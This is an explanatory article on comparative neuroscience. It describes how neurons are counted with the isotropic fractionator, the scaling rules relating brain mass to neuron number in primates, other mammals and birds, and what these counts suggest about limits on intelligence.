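# Neuron counts in primates and birds, and what they show about limits on intelligence

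## How neurons are counted and what a ceiling on intelligence would mean

Biologists compare the brains of different species partly by their number of neurons, the cells that receive electrical and chemical signals, combine them and pass the result on to other cells. The brain's other cells, mostly glial cells that support the neurons, are called non-neuronal cells. Comparative studies long relied on the brain's weight or volume, because counting cells was slow. Since 2005, biologists have used a quick method to count neurons in more than 200 vertebrate species. These counts have contributed to a debate about whether the brains of mammals, including humans, have reached a ceiling, a level of intelligence that a brain of that kind cannot exceed.

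Brain size is an unreliable guide to cognitive ability across species. Primates have a cognitive advantage over other mammals with brains of similar size. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading proposal that this advantage comes mainly from the larger number of neurons in primate brains. Some birds also do better than their brain size would suggest. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) describes an experiment in which Kabadayi, Taylor, von Bayern and Osvath tested self-control in ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws. Each bird learned to take food from an opaque tube through its open ends, and then the experimenters replaced the tube with a transparent one. Birds passed if they went to an open end instead of pecking at the food through the wall. Ravens did as well as chimpanzees, whose brains have more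 than 25 times the volume, and jackdaws did better than capuchin monkeys, whose brains are more than 12 times as large as theirs.

A single task is weak evidence of general intelligence, as Chappell points out, and practice with transparent objects may help an animal pass. But none of the three crow species improved over the test trials, so practice during the test does not explain their scores. Among the birds, larger-brained species did better. Brain size predicted performance within a group of related species but not between groups, which suggests that a gram of bird brain differs in some way from a gram of monkey brain.

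Parrots pose the same problem. A macaw's brain is the size of an unshelled walnut and a macaque monkey's is the size of a lemon, yet the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'* (2016). The study behind that comparison, *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016), found that parrot and songbird brains have on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass.

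### Parts of the brain, neuron density and the scaling exponent

Most of the counts divide the brain into three parts. In mammals the largest by weight is usually the cerebral cortex, the layered outer part of the forebrain. The pallium is the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals and the corresponding tissue in birds, which is not a layered sheet. The *NSF Workshop Report*, on intelligent behaviour across animal species, describes the bird pallium as densely packed clusters, with some layering and columns in the sensory regions. A century ago the neurobiologist Ludwig Edinger mistook this tissue for an overgrown striatum, a deeper structure that he associated with instinct. Scientific American's *Bird Brains Have as Many Neurons as Some Primates* recounts how his names for its parts lasted until an international group of experts argued against them in 2005.

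The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is small and extremely dense with neurons. In *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians*, Neves, Ferreira and colleagues (2014) counted brain cells in two elephant shrews, a golden mole and two hyraxes, all small African mammals. On average, the cerebellum made up 13 per cent of the brain's mass and held 66 per cent of its neurons. The cortex, without the hippocampus, made up 45 per cent of the mass and held about 25 per cent of the neurons. Researchers usually count everything else, including the brainstem, together as "rest of brain".

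Neuron density, the number of neurons per unit of brain mass, varies a great deal between species. Biologists long assumed that it varied little, which would have made brain weight a fair stand-in for neuron number. The eastern rock elephant shrew, for example, has a 1.04-gram brain with 129 million neurons, or about 125,000 per milligram. The rock hyrax, a relative, has a 16.9-gram brain with 756 million neurons, or about 46,000 per milligram. The hyrax brain is 16 times heavier but has less than six times as many neurons.

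A scaling rule puts such a trend into a formula. If *M* is the mass of the brain and *N* its number of neurons, then across a group of species

$$M = c\,N^{b}$$

where *c* is a constant for the group and *b* is the scaling exponent. When *b* equals 1, mass grows in proportion to neurons and density stays the same in large and small brains. When *b* is more than 1, mass grows faster than neuron number, and density falls as brains grow. Neves and colleagues obtained an exponent of 1.45 for their five species, with a standard error of 0.16, so with so few animals the second digit means little. Larger samples give firmer values: Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite 1.291 for non-primate mammals taken together and 1.130 for primates. A tenfold increase in neurons then goes with a brain about 19.5 times heavier under the non-primate rule and about 13.5 times heavier under the primate one. The same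 rule can also run the other way round. Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, whose data cover 251 species of mammals, birds and reptiles, plot neurons against mass, and an exponent of 1.291 then turns into one of roughly 0.77.

### The isotropic fractionator

Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent, neuroscientists in Rio de Janeiro, published a method for counting neurons called the isotropic fractionator in 2005. Earlier researchers had ground up brain tissue and counted the cell nuclei in samples of the resulting fluid, but critics objected that the grinding might destroy some nuclei. From the 1960s stereology, which estimates cell numbers by counting in small frames placed on thin slices of tissue, became the standard. Herculano-Houzel and Lent returned to grinding up tissue and added an antibody that marks the nuclei of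 neurons.

Their method relies on the assumption that every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, so that a count of nuclei is a count of cells. *The Isotropic Fractionator* (Herculano-Houzel, 2014) gives the full protocol. The experimenter first hardens the brain in paraformaldehyde, a fixative, ideally for two to four weeks. Two weeks of fixing make the nuclei very resistant to friction, which answers the old objection. The experimenter then cuts the brain into the parts of interest and weighs each one. A careless cut puts cells into the wrong part, so the care taken here limits how reliable the count for any one part can be.

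To homogenize the tissue, the experimenter puts each piece into a glass tube with a detergent solution and works a glass piston up, down and round for 10 to 30 minutes, until no specks remain. The detergent dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclear membranes whole, so the tissue becomes a fluid full of loose nuclei. Large brains need many rounds of this. For the right half of one minke whale brain, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cut the cortex alone into 148 blocks and counted each block separately.

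The experimenter rinses the tube several times to collect any nuclei left on the glass, brings the fluid to a volume that can be read exactly, and adds DAPI, a dye that binds to DNA and makes every nucleus glow blue under ultraviolet light, whatever kind of cell it came from. After shaking the fluid, the experimenter puts four small samples into a counting chamber, a glass slide with a fine grid, and counts the nuclei under a microscope in a known volume of each sample, often 100 nanolitres (a ten-thousandth of a millilitre). If the standard deviation of the four counts is at least 15 per cent of their mean, the experimenter shakes the fluid and counts again.

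To find out how many of the nuclei belonged to neurons, the experimenter looks for NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most types of neuron but not in non-neuronal cells. The experimenter takes a small sample of the fluid, adds an antibody that binds to NeuN, makes the antibody visible with a fluorescent label, and examines at least 500 nuclei to see what share are labeled. The number of neurons is the total number of nuclei times that share. Processing one structure takes about a day.

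Suppose the four samples contain on average 120 nuclei per 100 nanolitres, which is 1.2 million per millilitre. If the whole suspension measures 10 millilitres, the piece of tissue had 12 million cells. If 40 per cent of the nuclei carry the NeuN label, 4.8 million cells were neurons and 7.2 million were not. If the piece weighed 100 milligrams, its neuron density would be 48,000 per milligram, close to that of a hyrax brain. A count of 120 is large enough to be steady, because chance alone makes it vary by about its square root, 11, or 9 per cent, and averaging four samples brings this below 5 per cent. Herculano-Houzel advises concentrating the fluid whenever a sample contains fewer than 50 or 60 nuclei.

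### Why the mixing matters

Neurons are spread very unevenly through a brain. In the elephant shrew, the cerebellum has about 530,000 neurons per milligram, the cortex 46,000 and the rest of the brain 35,000. Density also differs between the layers and regions of the cortex. Anyone who counts neurons on slices has to choose enough frames, in the right places, to represent this variation.

Counting neurons in slices of tissue is laborious. To estimate the number in one region of one hemisphere, Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number in chimpanzee*, placed frames 40 micrometres square and 10 deep at 316 sites on ten slices, then scaled up the count according to the fraction of the tissue that the frames covered. The slices also shrank, from 50 micrometres thick when cut to an average of 16.8 when measured under the microscope. Shrinkage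 can bias the result if it is not corrected or if it differs between the surface and the middle of a slice.

The samples in the isotropic fractionator are just as small. Four samples of 100 nanolitres from a 10-millilitre suspension make up one part in 25,000. Such small samples are enough because shaking makes the suspension uniform, which is what "isotropic" refers to. The calculation doesn't use the volume of the original tissue, so shrinkage doesn't affect the count. Grinding destroys the anatomy, so the method gives the number of neurons in a dissected piece but not their positions, shapes or connections.

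### Checks against stereology

Miller and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison, on the primary visual cortex of one 53-year-old female chimpanzee. They flattened the cortex of the right hemisphere, divided the visual area into 61 pieces and turned each into a suspension. They counted the suspensions by eye and again with a flow cytometer, a machine that counts labelled particles as they pass a laser. For stereology, they sliced the left hemisphere.

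| Method | Hemisphere | All cells (millions) | Neurons (millions) | Neurons per cubic millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic fractionator, counted by eye | right | 998 | 652 | 126,000 |
| Isotropic fractionator, flow cytometer | right | 1,016 | 665 | 128,000 |
| Stereology | left | 961 | 695 | 146,000 |

The totals agree closely, with counting by eye giving 6 per cent fewer neurons than stereology. The densities differ more, by about 14 per cent, partly because the two preparations gave different volumes for the same area. Each method was used on a different hemisphere, so some of the gap may be a real difference between left and right. The comparison covers only one region of one animal, so it cannot support broader conclusions.

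In birds the discrepancy ran the other way. Ngwenya, Nahirney and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of estimates of neuronal number obtained using the isotropic fractionator method*, counted neurons in day-old chicks and found that stereology gave the lower figure in every comparison, with all estimates within 16 per cent of one another. If grinding regularly destroyed many nuclei, the isotropic fractionator should have given the lower count. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* still lists damage to nuclei as a possible cause of undercounting, and adds that the counts depend on how well the stains pick out their targets. The stain NeuN misses a few types of neuron, the best known being Purkinje cells, which are large but make up a tiny share of the neurons in the cerebellum.

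Counts of human glial cells provide another check on the isotropic fractionator. For half a century, researchers believed that the human brain had about 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells. The isotropic fractionator gave fewer than one glial cell per neuron. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a review of 150 years of counting, found that the original data from slices agreed with the new method, supporting a ratio of about one to one.

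A counting error of 10 or 15 per cent would matter in a comparison of two strains of mice. It matters much less across species, where biologists expect differences large enough to outweigh it, as Neves, Guimarães and colleagues note in *The reliability of the isotropic fractionator method* (2019). If the method missed 10 per cent of neurons in every species, the constant *c* would change but the scaling exponent *b* would not. A percentage error that grew with brain size would distort the exponent, and the open disputes concern very large brains. Goriely questions the usual human figure in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), and Lent defends it in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). For the minke whale, stereology gives four times as many cortical neurons as the isotropic fractionator.

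### Three meanings of "no ceiling was reached"

Headroom is the distance between the most intelligent existing brains and a ceiling on intelligence. The claim that evolution left headroom in mammalian brains may mean that brains could still gain neurons under the existing scaling rule, that a gram of brain tissue could hold more neurons, or that more neurons would bring more intelligence. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the other two.

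Adding neurons under the existing rule means growing a bigger brain of the same type, and the exponent determines how much bigger. To double its neurons, a non-primate lineage with an exponent of 1.291 needs a brain 2.4 times as heavy, and a primate lineage with an exponent of 1.130 needs one 2.2 times as heavy. If the largest brains in a group fall on the line that the smaller ones define, the rule has held up to that size. Neuron counts cannot show that it would hold beyond the largest living species, or that an animal could feed, cool, carry and give birth to the larger brain.

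To pack more neurons into each gram of brain, a lineage would have to change its existing relation between neuron number and brain mass. Lineages have done this, but rarely. Kverková and colleagues found only four major shifts in that relation in more than 300 million years: at the origin of birds, of mammals, of monkeys and apes, and of the core land birds, the group that contains parrots, songbirds, owls, hawks and falcons. So the density typical of a group can change. But Kverková and colleagues take the small number of shifts as a sign of strong constraints, and people who think mammals were stuck can cite it as readily as people who think they were not.

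Cell counts alone cannot show whether more neurons would bring more intelligence. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite evidence that the number of cortical neurons correlates with cognitive ability in primates and birds. Kverková and colleagues write that a brain's processing capacity depends on the number of neurons, the connections and distances between them, and the speed at which signals travel, and they note that researchers still dispute which parts of the brain matter most. Erich Jarvis, a neurobiologist who studies vocal learning in birds, welcomed the bird counts but told Scientific American that proof of a direct effect on intelligence was still to come. One could consistently believe that a mammal could have had twice as many neurons but been little cleverer, or that intelligence rises steadily with neuron number but no mammal could have had many more.

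Evolution may also stop adding neurons far from any physical limit, because the benefit of extra neurons doesn't justify the food they require. Reptiles seem to be an example. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million neurons in its brain, about half as many as a goldcrest, a songbird that weighs 4.5 grams. Kverková and colleagues attribute reptiles' low neuron counts to the need to save energy, since neurons use energy even when the animal is at rest and cold-blooded animals survive by using little.

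## Neuron counts in primates and other mammals

Mammals have far more neurons than reptiles of similar size, but how much brain they need for each extra neuron depends on the kind of mammal. On a plot of brain mass against neuron number, the primates (lemurs, monkeys, apes and humans) fall along one line and most other mammals fall along a steeper one. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give a formula for each, with *M* in grams:

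$$M_{\text{non-primate}} = e^{-23.795}\,N^{1.291}$$

$$M_{\text{primate}} = e^{-21.061}\,N^{1.130}$$

The exponents have standard errors of 0.041 and 0.036, so the gap between them, 0.161, is about three times its standard error. The non-primate line covers rodents and rabbits, hoofed mammals, carnivorans such as dogs and bears, marsupials, moles and shrews, and afrotherians, the African group that includes elephants and hyraxes.

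Under the two formulas, a brain with ten times as many neurons has 19.5 times the mass in non-primates and 13.5 times the mass in primates. The formulas give the same mass, roughly 0.15 grams, at 24 million neurons, so they differ little for very small brains, and the gap widens as brains grow. At one billion neurons, a non-primate brain would weigh 19 grams and a primate brain 11 grams. At 100 billion neurons, they would weigh 7.4 and 1.9 kilograms.

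Real animals show the same divergence. The capybara, a large rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75-gram brain, while the capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion in a 52-gram brain. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues, 2014), a study of even-toed hoofed mammals, compares a pig with a bonnet monkey. The pig has 2.2 billion neurons in a 68-gram brain, and the monkey has 3.8 billion in a 62-gram brain. They have nearly the same number of non-neuronal cells, 4.6 billion in the pig and 4.9 billion in the monkey. Cows and chimpanzees both have brains of about 400 grams, but the two formulas give about 10 billion neurons for the cow and 25 billion for the chimpanzee.

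The whole-brain exponents understate the contrast, because each part of the brain scales differently. Each mass in this table is ten raised to an exponent that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report.

| Part of the brain | Non-primate exponent | Growth in mass for ten times the neurons | Primate exponent | Growth in mass for ten times the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1.291 | 19.5-fold | 1.130 | 13.5-fold |
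| Cerebral cortex | 1.576 | 38-fold | 1.087 | 12-fold |
| Cerebellum | 1.225 | 17-fold | 0.976 | 9.5-fold |
| Rest of brain | 1.845 | 70-fold | 1.198 | 16-fold |

For the same increase in neurons, a non-primate cortex needs about three times as much extra tissue as a primate cortex. The difference is much smaller for the whole brain because most neurons are in the cerebellum, where neuron density falls more slowly with size.

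Pooling all the non-primates also hides differences among them. Neves and colleagues list a whole-brain exponent of 1.499 for rodents and rabbits but only 1.016 for moles and shrews, whose brain mass grows almost in proportion to neuron count. The second figure comes from five species of very small animals, so it is weak evidence about larger brains of that type. Individual species can also fall far from the fitted line. The raccoon has twice as many neurons as expected in every part of its brain, and the brown bear has only about a quarter of the expected number in its cortex.

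### Why density falls in most mammals

Researchers who use the isotropic fractionator explain the two rules by the size of neurons, which the method does not measure. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, infer neuron size from cell density in 41 species. Across all the groups of mammals they studied, and in every main part of the brain, tissue mass grows with the number of non-neuronal cells to the power 1.020 ± 0.026, so a milligram of brain has about as many of these cells in a shrew as in a human. If neurons become less dense while the other cells stay equally dense, the neurons must be taking up the extra space.

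Herculano-Houzel and her co-authors compare the tissue to a bowl of peaches. Counting the stones gives the number of peaches, and if a bowl of the same size has fewer stones, its peaches must be bigger. A neuron's size here includes its cell body, its dendrites (the branches that receive signals) and its axon (the fibre that carries signals away). The method cannot show which of these grew.

Cortical neuron density scales with the number of neurons to the power −0.688 ± 0.052 in non-primates and −0.150 ± 0.064 in primates. A cortex with a hundred times as many neurons would therefore have about 1/24 of the density in a non-primate and about half in a primate. The primate exponent is uncertain, because the same paper also gives an exponent of 1.087 for the scaling of primate cortical mass with the number of neurons, which implies a density exponent of −0.087. The two fits probably rest on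 different sets of species, but both primate exponents are far from the non-primate one.

Some direct evidence supports the inference about size. Herculano-Houzel and her co-authors cite work by Elston and Manger, who found that dendrites grow steeply with cortical area across rodent species and much less across primates.

The primary visual cortex alone does not explain why primates have more cortical neurons than other mammals. In monkeys this region is extremely dense and holds about a third of cortical neurons, but by itself it would give primates only around 30 per cent more neurons than other mammals. Monkeys have three to five times as many cortical neurons as rodents or hoofed mammals with a cortex of the same mass. The mouse cortex is also densest in the primary visual area.

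Primates seem to save space partly by limiting their wiring. According to a review by Herculano-Houzel in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013, edited by Striedter, Avise and Ayala), cortical volume should rise with neuron number to the power 4/3 if the pattern of connections stays the same as the cortex grows. Primate cortical volume rises more slowly than that, and as the cortex gains neurons, a smaller share of them send an axon into the white matter, the long fibres beneath the cortex. The number that do rises with total neuron number to the power 0.841, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons has only about seven times as many sending axons into the white matter.

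Herculano-Houzel and her co-authors infer that the common ancestor of afrotherians, rodents, hoofed mammals, moles and shrews lived more than 100 million years ago and followed the scaling rule for the cortex that these groups still share, and that primates departed from it. Kverková and colleagues place the main shift later, at the origin of monkeys and apes, which follow the same scaling line as some birds. On either dating, primates did not become denser than their small ancestors. The smallest primates have about the same cortical density as other mammals with a cortex of that size, and primates kept most of that density as they evolved to be larger. This bears on the debate about headroom because at least one mammalian lineage escaped the usual loss of density without packing neurons more tightly than small mammals already did.

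### The human brain as a scaled-up primate brain

Humans long looked like an exception among mammals because a human brain is five to seven times heavier than expected for a mammal of human body size. The old textbook figure of 100 billion neurons was not based on a count of a whole brain, and adding up published figures for the separate parts gave totals from 75 to 125 billion.

The first primate counts appeared in 2007, when Herculano-Houzel, Collins, Wong and Kaas examined six species, from marmosets to macaques, and the tree shrew, a close relative of primates. BioNumbers, a Harvard database, records their table in *Comparative cellular composition of the brain of the tree shrew and six primate species*. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, gives the exponents relating mass to neuron count as 1.056 for the whole brain, 1.077 for the cortex, 0.990 for the cerebellum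 and 1.013 for the rest. These fits predict that a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms should have 93 billion neurons. No human brain went into them, so human counts could test the prediction.

Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, tested it on the brains of four Brazilian men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, none of whom had shown cognitive impairment. Counting the cells in each brain took four to six weeks. The brains averaged 1,509 grams, with 86.1 billion neurons and 84.6 billion other cells. The table compares the counts with what the 2007 rules predict for a primate structure of the same mass.

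| Structure | Mass (g) | Neurons expected (billions) | Neurons counted (billions) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1,508 | 93.8 | 86.1 | −8% |
| Cerebral cortex | 1,233 | 22.4 | 16.3 | −27% |
| Cerebellum | 154 | 77.9 | 69.0 | −11% |
| Rest of brain | 118 | 0.62 | 0.69 | +11% |

This is a good match for the whole brain, since the four men had between 78.8 and 95.4 billion neurons and the predicted figure falls within that range. The match is worse for the cortex, where the prediction of 22.4 billion is almost three standard deviations above the counted average. Azevedo and colleagues rightly point out that the human deviations are no larger than those of the six species used to derive the rule, but this also shows that the rule gives only a rough estimate for any one species. The sample was also small and included no women, and human cortical counts vary twofold or more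 between individuals, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024).

The human cortex makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but has only 19 per cent of its neurons, while the cerebellum has 80 per cent of the neurons in a tenth of the mass. The cortex also has a small share of the neurons in most other mammals, and that share is not necessarily larger in species whose cortex takes up more of the brain. Among 18 species of rodents, primates, moles and shrews, the cortex ranged from 42 per cent of brain mass in the mouse to 82 per cent in humans, yet in 15 of them it had between 13 and 28 per cent of the neurons.

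The human brain is called a "scaled-up primate brain" because it has about as many neurons as the scaling rule predicts for a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms, but the rule does not explain why one primate has a brain that heavy. Whether the human brain is unusually large for the body depends on the comparison group. Based on the primates in the original sample, which included no great apes, a 75-kilogram primate should have a brain of 1,362 grams, and the human brain is only about 11 per cent heavier. But gorillas and orangutans match or exceed humans in body size and have brains a third as heavy. Herculano-Houzel argues that the apes are the exception, with bodies too large for their brains. That is possible, but one could just as easily take the apes as the standard and call the human brain too large.

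### A rodent brain with as many neurons

Under the primate scaling rule, a large brain needs much less mass than a rodent brain with the same number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel calculated that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, the human count, would weigh 35 kilograms, more than four times as much as a sperm whale's, and judged that an animal probably could not grow one. Azevedo and colleagues calculated that a rodent brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh over 45 kilograms and belong to an animal of 109 tonnes. A rodent brain that weighed as much as a human's would have only 12 billion neurons.

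These figures use the rodent exponent available at the time, 1.550. Later samples gave lower exponents, and changing the exponent changes the result a great deal because the formula is extrapolated far beyond the rodents sampled. The largest rodent brain in the sample, the capybara's, has about a fiftieth as many neurons as a human brain. The first row of the table is Herculano-Houzel's own estimate, and the others are calculated from the published formulas.

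| Rule | Exponent | Mass of a brain with 86 billion neurons | Neurons in a 1.5 kg brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodents, first sample | 1.550 | 35 kg | 12 billion |
| Rodents and rabbits, later sample | 1.499 | about 20 kg | about 15 billion |
| All non-primates, 2025 compilation | 1.291 | about 6 kg | about 29 billion |
| Primates | 1.130 | about 1.6 kg | about 80 billion |

Some living whales have brains that weigh six kilograms, so the claim that no non-primate could reach the human total depends on assuming that all non-primate brains scale like rodent brains. The claim is much stronger for the cortex. With the non-primate cortical exponent of 1.576, a cortex with 16.3 billion neurons would weigh about 19 kilograms, more than twice as much as the whole brain of any living animal.

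### How linear the primate rule is

Both 2009 papers describe the human brain in their titles as a linear or "isometric" enlargement of a primate brain, meaning that brain mass grows in exact proportion to the number of neurons. With exponents like 1.056, that was a reasonable approximation. Gabi, Collins and colleagues (2010), in *Cellular scaling rules for the brains of an extended number of primate species*, then counted neurons in five more primates, found that these species and humans fit the earlier rules, and described the updated exponents as similar to the earlier ones.

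Small differences in the exponent relating brain mass to neuron count matter over a long range. *Not All Brains Are Made the Same* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) gives a whole-brain exponent of 1.130 for twelve primates, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.050 to 1.211, which excludes the value of 1 for strict proportionality. A hundredfold increase in neurons leaves 77 per cent of the original neuron density at an exponent of 1.056, 55 per cent at 1.130, and only 26 per cent at the non-primate exponent of 1.291. Neuron density therefore falls as primate brains get larger, but far more slowly than in other mammals.

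For the cortex the exponent is 1.087, with an interval from 0.922 to 1.251. The interval includes 1, and Herculano-Houzel notes that a straight line fits equally well. At the upper end of the interval, though, a hundredfold increase in neurons would cut neuron density by two-thirds. The data are therefore consistent with proportional growth in primate cortex but do not establish it.

The shortage of data on large primates makes it hard to tell whether humans fit the primate pattern. The 2011 sample includes the mouse lemur, marmoset, galago and several monkeys, but nothing between the baboon, whose brain weighs about 150 grams, and humans, whose brains weigh about ten times as much. Humans therefore have a strong effect on the slope of the line they are being compared with. The great apes would fill the gap, but the evidence on them is thin. For gorillas and orangutans, the researchers counted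 cells in the cerebellum of one gorilla and some orangutans, and inferred the rest of the brain from the primate rules. The estimates of eight to nine billion cortical neurons in these apes are therefore based on the primate rules and can't be used to test them.

The available cortical counts hint that the largest primate brains have fewer neurons than expected. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues compare the counts with those a primate formula predicts from brain mass. The rhesus monkey has 1.7 billion cortical neurons against a predicted 1.9 billion, and the baboon has 2.9 billion against 3.0 billion. The chimpanzee has 6 to 7 billion against 8.2 billion, and humans have 16.3 billion against 24.5 billion. The shortfall is small in the monkeys and reaches a third in humans. Chimpanzees and humans are too few species to tell a trend from chance. If the trend is real, extending the formula beyond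 humans would overestimate how many cortical neurons a larger primate brain could have.

### The elephant and the trouble with total counts

Before anyone had counted the cells of an elephant brain, Herculano-Houzel predicted how many neurons one weighing 4,200 grams would have. The rodent rules gave 23 billion neurons, 3 billion of them in the cortex, while the primate rules gave 241 billion, with 62 billion in the cortex.

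Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, then counted the neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant. The brain weighed 4,619 grams and had 257 billion neurons, three times the human total and close to the number forecast for a primate brain of that size. That total alone does not show that elephants pack neurons as monkeys do or that they far outrank humans.

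The breakdown by part reverses this picture:

| Structure | Elephant mass (g) | Elephant neurons (billions) | Human mass (g) | Human neurons (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 2,848 | 5.6 | 1,233 | 16.3 |
| Cerebellum | 1,172 | 250.7 | 154 | 69.0 |
| Rest of brain | 565 | 0.7 | 118 | 0.7 |

The cerebellum has 97.5 per cent of the elephant's neurons. The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as the human cortex but has about a third as many neurons, 5.6 billion. This matches the number the afrotherian rule gives for a cortex of that mass, and it is much closer to the number from the rodent rule than to the one from the primate rule. The cortical grey matter, the layer that contains most of the cell bodies, has about 3,700 neurons per milligram in the elephant, 21,000 in humans and 122,000 in the mouse. Under each square millimetre of cortical surface, the elephant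 has about 11,000 neurons and humans have 80,000.

Most mammals, including humans, have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex. The elephant has 45. At the usual ratio, its cerebellum would have about 23 billion neurons and its whole brain about 30 billion. The brown bear also has a high ratio, 37 to one, but that seems to be because it has unusually few cortical neurons.

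Herculano-Houzel and her co-authors suggest that the elephant's extra neurons handle sensation and movement, either for the trunk or for the very low-pitched calls elephants use to communicate. This is a guess, because they had no data on how the elephant's cerebellum connects to its cortex. The count also comes from a single animal. Neuron numbers commonly differ by 20 to 50 per cent between individuals of one species, which could shift the cortical figure by a few billion but could not reduce the ratio from 45 to four.

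The result also led Herculano-Houzel's group to revise the theory it was testing. The group had proposed that cognitive ability follows the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, but the elephant has about three times as many as humans. The group then concluded that the number in the cortex is what matters and that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons serve other functions. This may well be right. Humans have more cortical neurons than any other species counted with the isotropic fractionator, although stereology gives higher counts for some whales. But the group narrowed its measure after the elephant didn't fit the broader one, so the elephant isn't independent evidence for the narrower one.

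## Neuron counts in birds

A raven's 14-gram brain has about as many neurons as a pig's 68-gram brain. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* reported the first systematic counts for birds. It covered 28 species, including 11 parrots and 13 songbirds, six of which belong to the crow family. The other four were the emu, the barn owl, the pigeon and the red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, according to IFLScience's *Ounce For Ounce, Birds Have More Neurons In Their Brains Than Mammals*.

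The songbird brains weighed between 0.36 and 14.13 grams and had between 136 million and 2.17 billion neurons, according to MRCVSonline, a veterinary news site. The parrot brains weighed between 1.15 and 20.73 grams and had between 227 million and 3.14 billion neurons. On average, these brains had twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass, and Vanderbilt University reported that they had two to four times as many as rodent brains of the same mass. Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons with the isotropic fractionator, which earlier researchers had used for mammals, so the counting method does not explain the gap.

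The primate formula that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues published can be used to check the claim species by species. The table compares some of the birds with a primate brain of the same mass. Zhang's 2018 master's thesis at Charles University in Prague, *Pravidla buněčného škálování mozku u hrabavých ptáků*, lists the counts. For the thesis, Zhang counted the neurons of the last two species, which are galliforms (the order of chickens, quails, pheasants and turkeys).

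| Bird | Brain (g) | Neurons counted (millions) | Primate formula (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern rosella (parrot) | 2.72 | 642 | 300 | 2.1 |
| Azure-winged magpie (crow family) | 3.39 | 741 | 370 | 2.0 |
| Rook (crow family) | 8.36 | 1,509 | 810 | 1.9 |
| Grey parrot | 8.83 | 1,566 | 850 | 1.8 |
| Raven (crow family) | 14.14 | 2,171 | 1,300 | 1.7 |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw (parrot) | 20.73 | 3,136 | 1,820 | 1.7 |
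| Indian peafowl (galliform) | 6.19 | 571 | 620 | 0.9 |
| Yellow-knobbed curassow (galliform) | 9.02 | 653 | 870 | 0.8 |

The parrots and crows have roughly twice as many neurons as the formula predicts for a primate brain of the same mass, though the advantage shrinks a little as the brains get bigger. Few of the primates behind the formula have brains this small, so the predictions are approximate. The two galliforms have fewer neurons than a primate brain of the same mass would, so only some birds have densely packed neurons. Kocourek, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew the same conclusion in *Cellular scaling rules for brains of the galliform birds* from 15 galliform species, whose brains have on average half as many neurons as parrot and songbird brains of the same mass.

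### How density changes as bird brains grow

Galliform brains follow a scaling rule much like that of non-primate mammals. With mass in grams, Zhang fitted

$$M = 1.583 \times 10^{-11}\,N^{1.331}$$

with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the exponent from 1.168 to 1.516. A galliform brain with ten times as many neurons would be 21 times heavier. The exponents for separate parts of the brain also resemble the mammalian ones. The forebrain row compares the telencephalon of galliforms with the cerebral cortex of mammals. The telencephalon is the front part of the brain, made up of the pallium and the deeper subpallium, which includes the striatum.

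| Part | Galliforms | Non-primate mammals | Primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1.331 | 1.291 | 1.130 |
| Forebrain | 1.452 | 1.576 | 1.087 |
| Cerebellum | 1.197 | 1.225 | 0.976 |

Zhang found no reliable difference in slope between the whole-brain lines of galliforms, songbirds and parrots (p = 0.184), but a test on so few species can't show that the slopes are equal. Galliforms start from a lower neuron density, and the gap stays about as wide in large brains as in small ones. The extremes of the 2016 sample give rough estimates of the slopes. From the lowest to the highest songbird values, brain mass rises 39-fold and neuron number 16-fold, an exponent of about 1.3. For parrots, the rises are 18-fold and 14-fold, an exponent of 1.1, though starting from the eastern rosella instead raises it to almost 1.3. Whole-brain neuron density therefore does fall as parrot and songbird brains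 get larger, and it may fall faster than in primates.

Their pallium keeps its density much better. Ströckens (2022) reports an exponent close to 1 for the pallium of songbirds and parrots, as in the primate cortex, and Zhang notes that neuron density in their telencephalon does not fall significantly with brain size. The density of the whole brain can still fall because its make-up changes. The cerebellum is the densest part of a bird's brain, and in songbirds and parrots its share of both mass and neurons shrinks as the brain grows. The pallium, which is dense but less so than the cerebellum, makes up a larger share of a large parrot brain.

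### Pallium and cerebellum

Parrots and songbirds also differ from mammals in how their neurons are distributed across the brain. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reanalyses the 2016 counts to help explain why one midbrain structure is so large in parrots. For each neuron in the cerebellum, parrots have 1.6 in the pallium, songbirds 0.98 and mammals 0.26. This ratio also rises faster with brain size in parrots than in songbirds.

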